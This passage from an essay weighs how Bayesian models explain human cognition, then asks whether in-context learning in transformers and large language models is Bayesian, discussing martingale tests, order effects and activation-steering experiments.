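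The main difficulty with instrumentalism is that a model can predict behaviour without explaining it, just as a falling barometer predicts a storm without explaining it. Zednik and Jäkel (2014), in *How does Bayesian reverse-engineering work?*, add that instrumentalism gives researchers no reason to expect a model's structure to reappear in the brain. A good fit to behaviour therefore wouldn't justify looking for neurons that encode a prior, though it might inspire someone to look.

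Realists think that the model describes something in the mind. One argument for realism is adapted from the philosophy of science, where realists say that the success of our best theories would be a miracle if the theories weren't at least roughly true. Similarly, if people's answers keep matching those of a Bayesian observer, perhaps people really do represent probabilities and combine them by something like Bayes' rule.

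Realists can also point out that neurons could do this fairly easily. In a group of neurons where each responds most strongly to a particular width, the pattern of activity can represent a probability for every width, with less activity where the probability is lower. The brain could combine the evidence from two such groups simply by adding their activity if the variance of each neuron's spike count is about equal to its mean, which is roughly true of sensory neurons. But Bowers and Davis reply that non-Bayesian theories predict the same variability, and that its prevalence in the brain may be overstated. Even if Bowers and Davis are wrong, showing that neurons could use Bayes' rule does not show that they do.

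The philosopher Michael Rescorla defends a more careful realism, in which the mind really has states that assign probabilities to hypotheses and that change roughly as Bayes' rule requires. He doesn't insist that the brain represents these probabilities explicitly. The best evidence for this view comes from experiments in which changing a prior in one task also affects judgements in another. People normally assume that light comes from above, and use this to tell bumps from dents by their shading. Wendy Adams, Erich Graf and Marc Ernst reported in 2004 that touching the shapes could change this assumption. When touch was consistent with light from a different direction, people's visual judgements of shape shifted to match, and so did their judgements in another task that they hadn't practised.

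That is hard to explain if each task has a separate lookup table. It supports the idea that people use a single assumption about light in several judgements. It is weaker evidence that the assumption is a probability distribution, because a single stored direction without probabilities could also carry over between tasks.

Maloney and Mamassian proposed a stricter test of transfer, which the experiment with the bars can illustrate. The A bars average 10 cm and the B bars 12 cm, and the best policy is to switch from "A" to "B" at 11 cm. A person could follow this policy by working out posterior probabilities or just by comparing each bar with a remembered length of 11 cm. Zednik and Jäkel point out that nobody could tell from the answers which procedure the person used.

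The procedures can lead to different behaviour when the task changes. A person might first practise with bars of which 88% are B, which moves the best switching point down to 10 cm. They then practise with equal numbers of A and B bars, but the penalty for calling an A bar "B" is 7.4 times the penalty for the opposite mistake, which moves the best switching point up to 12 cm. Finally, the experimenter announces that both changes now apply together. The changes cancel out, so the best switching point is 11 cm again. Someone who represents the prior and the penalties separately can combine them and switch at 11 cm from the first bar. Someone who has only learned two lengths has no reason to choose 11 cm without more practice. They could still get it by luck if they averaged the two lengths, so a good experiment would use changes that don't cancel out.

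### Explaining why the behaviour suits its environment

Griffiths and colleagues defend a third position, that a Bayesian model explains people's behaviour as a good solution to a problem they face, without making any claim about the mental steps that produce it. The best argument for this position is the one Shagrir and Bechtel made about stereo vision, that facts about the environment can explain things that facts about the mechanism can't. For example, in 2003 Zhiyong Yang and Dale Purves used a laser scanner to measure how far away objects are in everyday scenes, and found that some well-known illusions about distance and space make sense as adaptations to those distances.

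However, a behaviour can be optimal but occur for some other reason. The philosopher David Danks objected in 2008 that people might behave optimally through historical accident, or because they have no alternative. In the block example, suppose that people weighted sight twice as heavily as touch because of a quirk of anatomy, and that this happened to be the right weighting in one laboratory. The weighting would be optimal there, but that would not explain why people used it.

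Appealing to evolution doesn't automatically supply the missing cause. Natural selection works with whatever genes are available, and every intermediate form has to survive and reproduce. Love adds that selection also depends on the time and energy a mechanism uses, which rational analyses usually ignore. The optimal solution to the modeller's version of the problem may therefore be quite a poor one for an animal.

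Some Bayesians also value their models for describing perception, memory and reasoning with the same mathematics. Colombo and Stephan Hartmann doubted in 2015 that such unification explains behaviour, because two processes can obey the same equation and have nothing else in common.

### A guide to finding mechanisms

Zednik and Jäkel think that the debate has concentrated too much on the Bayesian model itself, which they see as the start of a search for mechanisms. Infinitely many algorithms can compute any function, so researchers need some way to decide which to try first, and a Bayesian model gives them several. They can ask whether people do the same calculation that the modeller used to find the ideal answer. They can borrow an algorithm from statistics or machine learning, where people have spent decades looking for efficient ways to do Bayesian inference. Or they can look for an algorithm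 that respects what psychologists know about the limits of memory and attention.

This position fits what many researchers do, and it explains how a model can be useful even if nothing in the brain resembles it. It also partly answers Jones and Love's criticism, because experiments can then test the proposed mechanism.

Its main difficulty is that a useful guide may still mislead. Zednik and Jäkel admit that the choice of algorithm depends heavily on which tools a researcher happens to know, and that two researchers may reach conflicting explanations of the same phenomenon. They also concede that successes are still fairly rare outside perception, simple decisions and category learning. If the search does succeed, I think much of the explanation of the behaviour comes from the mechanism.

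### Thinking with a few samples

Category learning is the best-known example of this approach. Anderson's rational analysis treats it as grouping objects, where the ideal learner considers every possible grouping and weights each by its probability. The number of groupings soon becomes enormous, so Anderson proposed a shortcut from artificial intelligence that assigns each object to a group as it arrives. Adam Sanborn, Griffiths and Daniel Navarro showed in *Rational Approximations to Rational Models* (2010) that this shortcut isn't guaranteed to come close to the ideal. They compared it with two sampling methods from statistics that can get arbitrarily close to the ideal, given enough samples.

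The *particle filter* was the method that best matched people. It keeps a small set of hypotheses, called particles, and updates the set after each observation. It tends to copy hypotheses that predicted the observation well and drop those that predicted it badly.

A coin shows how this can produce a human bias. Suppose that a coin comes up heads either 80% or 20% of the time, with equal prior probability, and that someone sees one head and two tails. The exact posterior probability of the 80% coin is

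(0.8 × 0.2 × 0.2) / (0.8 × 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.8) = 0.2

in whatever order the tosses came. Now take a learner with only two particles, who draws both from the posterior after the first toss. If that toss is a head, both particles will be the 80% coin with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. The learner has then lost the other hypothesis, and no number of tails can bring it back. If the particles differ, each later toss reweights them and the learner draws two new ones. On average, 67% of the particles favour the 80% coin after heads-tails-tails, but only 13% do after tails-tails-heads.

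People also often give too much weight to early evidence. With more particles, both figures approach 20% and the bias disappears. Similar order effects were an important part of the evidence Sanborn and colleagues gave for the particle filter.

This approach partly answers the objection that Bayesian models only describe behaviour, because it specifies the steps of the computation and predicts mistakes that the ideal model doesn't. It also makes the computational and algorithmic levels harder to separate. Zednik and Jäkel observe that the rival approximations give slightly different answers, so they are different accounts of what people compute as well as how. They share only the account of why, since all of them approximate the same ideal.

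### The best use of limited resources

Lieder and Griffiths (2020) turned this idea into a general method in *Resource-rational analysis*. The method follows the steps of Anderson's rational analysis, but the researcher also specifies how much of the mind's limited computational resources each operation uses, and predicts that people use the algorithm that best balances accuracy against resource use.

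For example, suppose that one of two answers is correct with probability 0.7. Always choosing it gives 70% accuracy. Many people instead choose it about 70% of the time, which is called probability matching and gives only 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% accuracy. A person who draws one sample from the posterior and acts on it will do this. Drawing seven samples and choosing the majority answer raises accuracy to 65%.

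Whether the extra samples are worthwhile depends on how long they take. Suppose each sample takes a tenth of a second and the person wants as many correct answers per second as possible. A single sample is best if giving an answer takes one second, and seven are best if it takes ten. Edward Vul and colleagues used this kind of reasoning in *One and Done?* (2014) to argue that very few samples are often enough. The account therefore predicts that people should match probabilities less when each answer takes longer to give, which does not follow from the description "people match probabilities" alone.

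Assumptions about the resources a computation uses need independent evidence, for the same reason priors do. A researcher who can decide how much each sample uses after seeing the data can justify almost any number of samples. Zednik and Jäkel object on more conceptual grounds to the levels that Griffiths and colleagues place between the computational and the algorithmic. If the computational level covers what the mind does and why, and the algorithmic level covers how, they don't see which question is left for a level in between.

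Love raises two objections to starting with an ideal and adding limits. First, an approximation inherits any arbitrary choices in the ideal it approximates. Second, people fall short of the ideal for many reasons besides limited capacity. In some tasks, extra capacity or more careful thought makes people do worse, and differences between people often reflect their style of thinking more than their capacity. Ageing and brain damage also affect people in different ways, which a single setting, such as the number of particles, is unlikely to capture. Resource-rational models can include more than one kind of limit, so the second objection is strongest against the simplest of them.

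### Starting from the algorithm

Love would rather start at the middle, algorithmic level, with a model of the mind's representations and steps, and work outwards to the brain and to the ideal solution. He doesn't think starting with the brain would work, because even a scanner that recorded every neuron at every moment wouldn't by itself tell us how to teach a class or treat depression.

His main example is SUSTAIN, a model of category learning that stores clusters of similar objects and forms a new cluster when an object doesn't fit. Love and his colleagues scanned people who were learning a rule with exceptions. They used the model to estimate, on each trial, how familiar an object should seem and how much the learner should adjust after feedback. Both quantities tracked activity in the medial temporal lobe, a region important for memory. A standard comparison between exceptions and ordinary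 objects found no significant difference, so they would have missed the pattern without the model.

Brain data can also help choose between algorithms that fit behaviour equally well. Psychologists have argued for decades about whether people learn a category by storing individual examples or by forming an average, called a prototype. On one classic task, both theories fit people's choices very well. Mack, Preston and Love (2013) found that the internal changes of the stored-examples model were easier to predict from brain activity than those of the prototype model.

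This is the kind of evidence that Jones and Love wanted, and a purely computational account couldn't have supplied it. But it counts against the Bayesian account less than one might expect, because Lei Shi and colleagues showed in 2010 that a model with stored examples can approximate Bayesian inference. The examples serve as samples from the prior, and their similarity to the new object serves as the likelihood. So people may store examples and still be approximately Bayesian. Starting with the algorithm also leaves open why people have this algorithm and not another, which was the complaint that led Anderson to rational analysis. Love accepts that one can extend his approach to the computational level, and wonders whether Marr's levels will still be useful once researchers routinely combine them.

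### Can approximation be too hard?

Johan Kwisthout, Todd Wareham and Iris van Rooij (2011) raised a different problem in *Bayesian Intractability Is Not an Ailment That Approximation Can Cure*. Many Bayesian models require NP-hard calculations. Unless P equals NP, which is an open question, any algorithm that solves every case of such a calculation needs time that grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the problem. Bayesians often reply that the mind only approximates the answer, but Kwisthout and colleagues cite proofs that approximating it can be intractable too.

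For example, suppose someone has 30 statements, each equally likely to be true or false, and a long list of requirements that each link three of them, such as "the first is true, the seventh is false or the twelfth is true". They want to estimate the probability that all the requirements hold, to within a factor of two. The estimate must be zero if no combination of truth values meets all the requirements, and positive if any does. A reliable estimate would therefore reveal whether the requirements can all be met, which is an NP-hard problem. Random sampling fails because, if just one of the roughly one billion combinations works, a thousand samples will almost certainly miss it.

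These proofs concern the worst case, which people may never face. For instance, if each requirement links only three consecutive statements, one can work along the list and check eight combinations for each of the 28 consecutive triples. Kwisthout and colleagues don't deny that brains might use the algorithms Bayesians propose, but they ask modellers to identify the restrictions that make a problem tractable and to show that people's problems satisfy them. This demand seems reasonable. It means that "people approximate Bayesian inference" is an incomplete account of what people compute unless it specifies the problems for which the approximation works.

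### When does a computational-level account explain?

An account can explain behaviour without describing the steps that produce it, but it has to do more than fit people's answers. Danks's objection suggests that the behaviour must exist partly because it fits the environment, so there has to be some process, such as learning or natural selection, that would have led to different behaviour in a different environment. Researchers also need evidence about the environment and people's goals that doesn't come from the behaviour they want to explain.

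The experiment on light and shading comes close to meeting these conditions. The experimenters controlled which direction of light was consistent with touch, and people's judgements changed when that direction changed. This explains why people see a particular shaded disc as a bump, even though it doesn't show how the visual system stores the direction of light. A doctor could not use this explanation to predict how damage to a particular brain region will affect the judgement, since that depends on the mechanism.

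By contrast, the model of how long people expect to wait on hold mostly describes their guesses, since its prior came from those guesses. If the same prior also predicted when callers hang up, it would be better evidence of what people believe about waiting times. Records of real calls could then help explain why they believe it.

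## Can the Bayesian account of in-context learning be proved wrong?

Critics of Bayesian models of the mind say that the models can fit anything if researchers are free to choose the prior, and that they describe behaviour without explaining it. How serious these criticisms are depends partly on how much researchers can learn about the system they study, and they can learn far more about a small transformer than about a person.

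### What researchers control in a network

Suppose a person sees 7 heads in 10 tosses and puts the chance of heads at 0.9. We can't check whether that answer fits their experience, because nobody has a record of every coin they have seen. But an experimenter who trains a transformer on coins knows the biases of those coins. If the biases were uniformly distributed, the Bayesian answer is 0.667, and a network that answers 0.9 is wrong. Raventós and colleagues could conclude that their networks were not Bayesian with respect to the training tasks only because they had set those tasks themselves.

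The training objective is also known, so researchers don't have to guess the utilities. They can test Danks's objection, that behaviour may be optimal by accident, by retraining a network on different tasks, as Feder and Urbanke did. This isn't possible with children, because the same child can't be raised again in a different environment. Researchers can also test claims about mechanism by patching the network's activations.

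Researchers lose much of this control with large language models. Ku and colleagues point out that the training data and weights of many leading systems are not available outside the companies that built them. Even the data would help only partly, because ordinary text does not come with a list of tasks and their probabilities. Companies also train their models further after pretraining, for example to follow instructions, so the finished model has not been trained only to minimise prediction error on text. Researchers explaining how such a model responds to examples are therefore almost as free to choose a prior as the psychologists whom Jones and Love criticised. One way around this problem is to test a prediction of the Bayesian account that holds for any prior.

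### A test that works for any prior

A sequence is *exchangeable* if its probability does not depend on the order of its items. For example, anyone who thinks a series of tosses comes from one coin with a fixed bias should give heads-heads-tails the same probability as tails-heads-heads. A Bayesian who treats the examples in a prompt as independent draws from one unknown task should also ignore their order, so a predictor that is not exchangeable is inconsistent with every prior over such tasks. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved the converse, that a predictor which treats an endless sequence as exchangeable makes the same predictions as a Bayesian with some prior over tasks of this kind.

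Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested a consequence of exchangeability called the *martingale property*. In symbols, for any number of steps k,

p(next item = z | data so far) = p(item k steps ahead = z | data so far)

This means that a model can't learn anything, on average, from its own guesses. With a uniform prior and 7 heads in 10 tosses, the probability of heads is 8/12, or 0.667. Now let the model guess the next toss and treat the guess as data. If it guesses heads, its prediction rises to 9/13, and if it guesses tails, its prediction falls to 8/13. It guesses heads two thirds of the time, so the average is

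2/3 × 9/13 + 1/3 × 8/13 = 0.667

If a guess of heads instead raised the prediction to 0.75 and a guess of tails lowered it to 0.60, the average would be 0.70. The model would have become more confident of heads without seeing another toss. Falck and colleagues call this an "introspective hallucination".

They give a medical example of why it matters. A company has results for 50 of the 100 patients in a drug trial. To decide whether to stop the trial early, it uses a language model to predict the remaining results one patient at a time. If the model's predictions drift along the way, its forecast for a patient depends on whether that patient is predicted first or last, although the order of patients carries no information in such a trial.

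A predictor can pass the test without being Bayesian. For example, a rule might move its predicted probability of heads a tenth of the way towards each new result, counting heads as 1 and tails as 0. From 0.7, it moves to 0.73 after heads and 0.63 after tails, which average 0.7 when weighted by the predicted probabilities of heads and tails. But heads followed by tails takes it to 0.657, while tails followed by heads takes it to 0.667, so the rule is not exchangeable.

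Failing the test also has a limited meaning. The next-token probabilities of any language model define a probability distribution over whole texts, and each prediction is that distribution's conditional probability given the text so far. In this weak sense every language model is Bayesian, and no experiment could show otherwise. A model that predicted that coins would drift towards heads would fail the martingale test while still obeying the rules of probability. The test can refute the more interesting hypothesis that the model treats the examples as independent evidence about one task. Falck and colleagues stated in the prompt that the observations were independent draws from a given type of distribution, which makes it harder to explain a failure by saying that the model had reason to treat them as dependent.

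### Results for six language models

The models were Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B, two sizes of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, all released between 2020 and 2023. They received three kinds of artificial data:

- coin tosses with a probability of heads of 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7;
- numbers from a normal distribution with variance 1 and a mean of −1, 0 or 1;
- short patient records in words, where the chance of a disease was 0.7 with a certain symptom and 0.3 without it.

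In the experiments with coins and numbers, each model saw 20, 50 or 100 observations and then generated 200 continuations, either half or twice as long as the data. One check compared the average of the first half of each continuation with the average of the second half. Another tested whether a generated value predicted later changes, which it shouldn't. The researchers ran the same procedure on an exact Bayesian predictor with a broad prior to find out how much variation to expect by chance. The choice of prior hardly mattered. In one setting, replacing the uniform prior with a very lopsided one moved the limits of the expected range by only about 0.0001.

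With 50 coin tosses and continuations of 25, most models stayed within the expected range, although GPT-4 fell outside it for two of the three coins. Failures were more common with continuations of 100 tosses. On normally distributed numbers, every model tested except GPT-3.5 clearly failed in the main setting, and GPT-3.5 deviated in others. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed on the patient records.

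A further experiment measured how uncertain the models were about the bias of a fair coin. The researchers estimated the bias from each continuation and recorded how widely the estimates varied. Under Bayesian inference, the spread should shrink at a known rate as the model sees more tosses, but for Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5 it shrank too slowly. With few tosses, GPT-3.5 was also overconfident. Mistral-7B and the larger GPT-3 came closer to the Bayesian rate.

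Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian. The long coin continuations are the weakest part of the evidence because, as they point out, a longer continuation has more chances to go wrong. If a model has a 1% chance of going wrong at each step, 22% of continuations of 25 tosses will contain an error, but 63% of continuations of 100 will. A model that was nearly always Bayesian could therefore fail the longer test. They discarded outlying continuations to reduce this problem. The failures on normally distributed numbers are harder to explain this way because they appeared in continuations only half as long as the data.

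These results refute the exact version of the Bayesian account for the models tested, unless its defenders give up the assumption that the models treat the examples as independent. But an error outside the expected range can still be small, and the test doesn't measure how much it worsens the model's predictions.

### How much does the order of the examples cost?

Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that language models are not exact Bayesian predictors for exchangeable data. They propose measuring the failure by how much log loss it adds relative to the Bayesian prediction.

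They split this extra loss into two parts. The first is the loss that would remain if the network averaged its predictions over all orders of the examples. The second is the loss added by using a single order, which is never negative. For example, suppose the Bayesian probability of heads is 0.7, and a network predicts 0.8 for one order of the tosses and 0.6 for another. The average is 0.7, so the first part is zero, and all of the extra loss, about 0.036 bits per prediction, comes from using a single order.

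They tested two sizes of Qwen2.5, an open-weight language model, on data with known Bayesian answers. After 256 coin tosses, the extra loss was 0.020 bits for the version with 7 billion parameters and 0.011 bits for the one with 14 billion. With four possible symbols instead of two, the losses were 0.039 and 0.022 bits. (To prevent infinite losses, the researchers mixed a 1% share of uniform guessing into each prediction.)

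These losses are small, but after 256 tosses almost any sensible method gives nearly the same answer. Chlon and colleagues therefore also tested shorter prompts, where the Bayesian prediction differs from the raw frequency. With four possible symbols, the smaller model's order-averaged prediction was closer to the Bayesian one than to the raw frequency by 3.3 bits after one example and by 0.76 bits after four. This shows that the model gives some probability to symbols it has not yet seen, which the raw frequency does not. But the raw frequency is a fairly weak baseline. Add-one smoothing, which counts each symbol as if it had already appeared once, did about as well as the researchers' Bayesian reference, and it is itself Bayesian for a uniform prior. The comparison is therefore evidence for smoothing over no smoothing, but it does not test Bayesian smoothing against a good non-Bayesian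 alternative.

On linear regression the match was much worse. With one input variable, the smaller model's predictions for the next digit were 0.77 bits from the Bayesian ones after four examples, 0.47 bits after 16 and 0.13 bits after 100. They were still closer to the Bayesian predictions than to those of least squares, which ignores the uncertainty about the coefficients. This is evidence that the model's predictions are less certain when it has fewer examples, as a Bayesian's would be, but after four examples they don't closely approximate the Bayesian ones.

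How much an arbitrary order worsens predictions also depends on the task. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, averaging over 16 orders of the examples reduced the log loss by only 0.003 bits and did not significantly change the accuracy. When models had to answer factual questions from retrieved passages, averaging over the order of the passages reduced the loss by about 0.15 bits per token for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.014 for Llama-3.1-8B.

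In their reply, Chlon and colleagues answer a different question from the one Falck and colleagues asked. A model can have a low log loss and still be quite noticeably inconsistent. Under the general bound that Chlon and colleagues prove, an average extra loss of 0.02 bits guarantees only that predictions from two random orders typically differ by no more than about 17 percentage points. That may not matter to someone who needs one good prediction, but it should matter to the company with the unfinished drug trial, which relies on 50 predictions in a row, each based partly on the model's earlier guesses. Chlon and colleagues did not measure how errors build up in that situation.

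Their version of the Bayesian account is also weaker than the original, because pretraining minimises log loss, so any well-trained network should do fairly well by that measure on familiar data. Researchers can still prove it wrong, but only if they say beforehand how much extra loss is too much and compare the network with serious alternatives. Without a limit, "close to Bayesian" could describe a gap of 0.01 bits or 0.77 bits.

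### Can one read a network's beliefs from its predictions?

Another approach is to find out which prior and posterior a network acts on, instead of assuming them. Aswadi and colleagues did this for coins by letting a transformer generate long sequences. They also did it for regression, where different beliefs can give the same average prediction. For example, a problem might have two unknown coefficients and a single example, x = (1, 1) and y = 1. One prior might lead to the belief that both coefficients are about 0.5, and another to the belief that one coefficient is 1 and the other 0, with both orders equally likely. For the new input (1, −1), the first belief implies an answer near 0, while the second implies an answer near 1 or −1. The average prediction is 0 in both cases.

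They trained transformers on a fixed list of regression tasks. When the list had eight tasks, the recovered prior matched the list, and the recovered posterior was right for prompts from listed tasks. For a prompt from an unlisted task, the recovered posterior matched neither the posterior for the list nor the posterior for the wider distribution the list was drawn from.

Aswadi and colleagues don't know whether the network really departed from both or their method failed. The method recovers a belief by treating a long generated sequence as if it came from a single task, which is justified only if the network's own sequences are at least approximately exchangeable in the long run. Falck and colleagues tested a closely related property, and many of their models failed. A large language model would have to pass tests of this kind before anyone could say what prior it has, and Aswadi and colleagues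 say it is unknown whether their method carries over to such models.

Inputs unlike anything in training raise a harder problem, because the Bayesian account may predict nothing about them. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (Tong, Zeng and Zhang, 2026) gives the example of a speaker of Indian English who asks a model to "revert" to a message, meaning reply to it. If the training data used that instruction only for undoing changes to code, its probability under the reply task is zero. Bayes' rule then gives the reply task a posterior of zero, however many examples of replies follow. If the instruction never appeared in training for any task, the rule divides zero by zero.

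Tong and colleagues deal with this by assuming that the evidence from a familiar instruction extends smoothly to the unfamiliar one, along a path between their representations in the model. The strange instruction then counts against the intended task by a finite factor, which enough examples can outweigh. If that factor is 1,000 and each example favours the intended task by a factor of 4, the two tasks are about equally likely after five examples, and the intended task has a probability of 98% after eight. But if every example comes with its own strange instruction that favours the wrong task by a factor of 5, more examples make the intended task less likely.

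As Tong and colleagues say, the pretraining distribution does not determine the size of the factor. Choosing the size to fit the model's answers would repeat the mistake that Bowers and Davis criticized. The assumption becomes testable if the same factor has to fit prompts of every length, because it then predicts how fast the model should recover as examples accumulate.

### Predictions that could have failed

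Some Bayesian models of networks have made predictions that could easily have turned out wrong. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* treats training as a choice between memorising the listed tasks and generalising to the distribution behind them. Memorising fits the training data better but is more complex, and the model assumes that networks start with a preference for simplicity, which the data gradually overcome. With three parameters fitted to part of the results from 11 training runs, the model predicted the outputs of transformers throughout training, including in conditions left out of the fit. In regression, it explained 97% of the variation. It also predicted that the time before a network switches from generalising to memorising grows more than proportionally with the number of tasks. This held for most of the range, but the last two networks switched later than predicted.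 The fitted parameters and the assumed measure of complexity give the model some freedom, but three parameters can't fit every possible pattern across so many conditions. The results support a revised account, in which a network is Bayesian given a preference for simplicity and a tendency to learn from data more slowly than an ideal learner would, rather than simply Bayesian for its training tasks.

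Another kind of prediction is about mistakes. Ku and colleagues describe how Thomas McCoy and others used the training objective in 2024 to predict errors like GPT-4's miscounting of letters when the answer is an uncommon number. The same prediction applies to decoding messages. Suppose a model finds that the letters support the correct sentence 20 times as strongly as a more ordinary one, but the ordinary sentence is 50 times as common in text. A Bayesian with that evidence should pick the ordinary sentence. When GPT-4 decoded a simple cipher, it was right 51% of the time if the answer was a probable sentence and 13% if it was an improbable string of words.

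This is a good test because the explanation depends on how common the answers are in text, which can be estimated without looking at the mistakes. But almost any kind of learner does better on outputs it has practised often, so the result mainly supports the claim that the training objective shapes behaviour, rather than Bayesian inference specifically. The Bayesian explanation also works only if the model is unsure how to decode the message, since the prior would make no difference if decoding were perfect. The computational level explains the direction of the errors, but not why the decoding is unreliable.

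Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, tested a Bayesian model on language models whose priors are unknown. They gave Llama-3.1-8B up to 128 questions asking whether it would say a particular statement, each followed by the answer a certain character, such as a narcissist, would give. They then measured how likely the model was to answer a new question in character. At the same time, they used *activation steering*, adding a fixed vector to the activations in one layer. The vector was the difference between the average activations for two contrasting types of prompt.

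Their idea is that steering changes the prior while the examples supply evidence. If so, the two should add up in the logarithm of the odds:

log odds of the character = a × (steering strength) + b + γ × N^(1 − α)

Here N is the number of examples, b is the log prior odds without steering, and a, γ and α are constants. With invented values of b = −6, γ = 1 and α = 0.5, the model reaches even odds after 36 examples. Steering that adds 2 to the log odds lowers this to 16, and steering that subtracts 2 raises it to 64.

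Bigelow and colleagues fitted the four constants for each character using some steering strengths, then predicted the model's answers at others. The predictions had an average correlation of 0.98 with its actual answers, and predictions of how many examples it takes to reach even odds had a correlation of 0.97. The result could have been different, since steering might have changed how much the model learned from each example instead of giving it a head start.

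However, nothing outside the experiment confirms that b is a prior. The researchers estimated it from the same kind of behaviour they wanted to explain, as Griffiths and Tenenbaum did with telephone waiting times. The formula also includes α, which makes later examples count for less when it is positive. Bigelow and colleagues based this on earlier findings about how language models learn, whereas a Bayesian who treats examples as independent would give each one its full weight, making α zero. The formula fits averages over many prompts better than individual answers. Very strong steering breaks the pattern, and in some models, such as Phi-4-mini, steering had no clear effect. The experiment therefore supports a simple law for combining examples and steering, and "prior" and "evidence" are a natural way to read its terms. Confirming this reading would require measuring the prior independently,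 for instance in a model trained on a known share of text by each character.

### When may one blame the algorithm?

Whether a result counts against the Bayesian account depends on which version of it someone is defending:

| Claim | Evidence against it |
|---|---|
| The network's outputs match the posterior predictive for a known prior | A gap larger than a limit set in advance |
| The outputs match it for some unknown prior over tasks with independent examples | Predictions that depend on the order of the examples, or that drift as the model adds its own guesses |
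| The Bayesian ideal explains why the network behaves as it does | Retraining on different tasks changes the ideal but not the network |
| The network computes with a posterior in its activations | Replacing the supposed posterior does not change the predictions accordingly |

The first three claims belong to the computational level and the last to the algorithmic level. When a network's predictions are wrong, a defender of the Bayesian account may say that the ideal is correct and the algorithm falls short of it. Ku and colleagues recommend looking for gaps between the ideal and the network's predictions, because these gaps show which behaviour needs an explanation at another level.

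Dalal and colleagues provide a good example of how to test the Bayesian account. They trained transformers on rules that shift all 16 symbols by the same number of places around a circle. When the symbols were ordinary numbers, a small network came within 0.12 bits of the correct uncertainty on average. When the symbols' meanings changed from one sequence to the next, with a key at the start of each, the error was 1.28 bits. Renaming the symbols makes no difference to an ideal Bayesian with the key, so the network was clearly not computing the posterior predictive.

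Dalal and colleagues then looked for the cause. A network 112 times as large did hardly any better, with an error of 1.17 bits. When arbitrary symbols kept fixed meanings, the error was only 0.009 bits. A network trained only to read the key was right every time, but one that had to read the key and then shift the symbol was right 18.6% of the time, about three times the rate for guessing. The difficulty is therefore in combining the two steps. This algorithmic-level explanation is legitimate because the researchers admitted that the outputs were wrong and tested the proposed cause in new experiments.

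Chlon and colleagues explain order effects nearly as well. Transformers receive information about each token's position, and when the researchers gave every example in Qwen2.5-7B the same set of positions, the variation between orders fell by a factor of about 21. Small transformers trained without position information showed no order effects, but the researchers had built them so that order could not matter.

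A model that fails the martingale test fails in its outputs, so the failure counts against any claim that the model computes Bayesian predictions. Calling the model "Bayesian at the computational level" and the failure a detail of the algorithm would be an evasion. A defender can't claim that the model computes Bayesian predictions when its outputs fit, then say that the computational level describes only the ideal solution when they don't.

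The same goes for the choice of which outputs to count. Ku and colleagues report that when GPT-4 states the probability that something will happen and the probability that it won't, the two often don't add up to 1. One could reasonably exclude this result by limiting the Bayesian account to the probabilities a model gives to tokens, rather than those it writes down. But the same restriction would exclude research that Ku and colleagues cite as evidence, which infers GPT-4's priors from its written estimates of how long things last.
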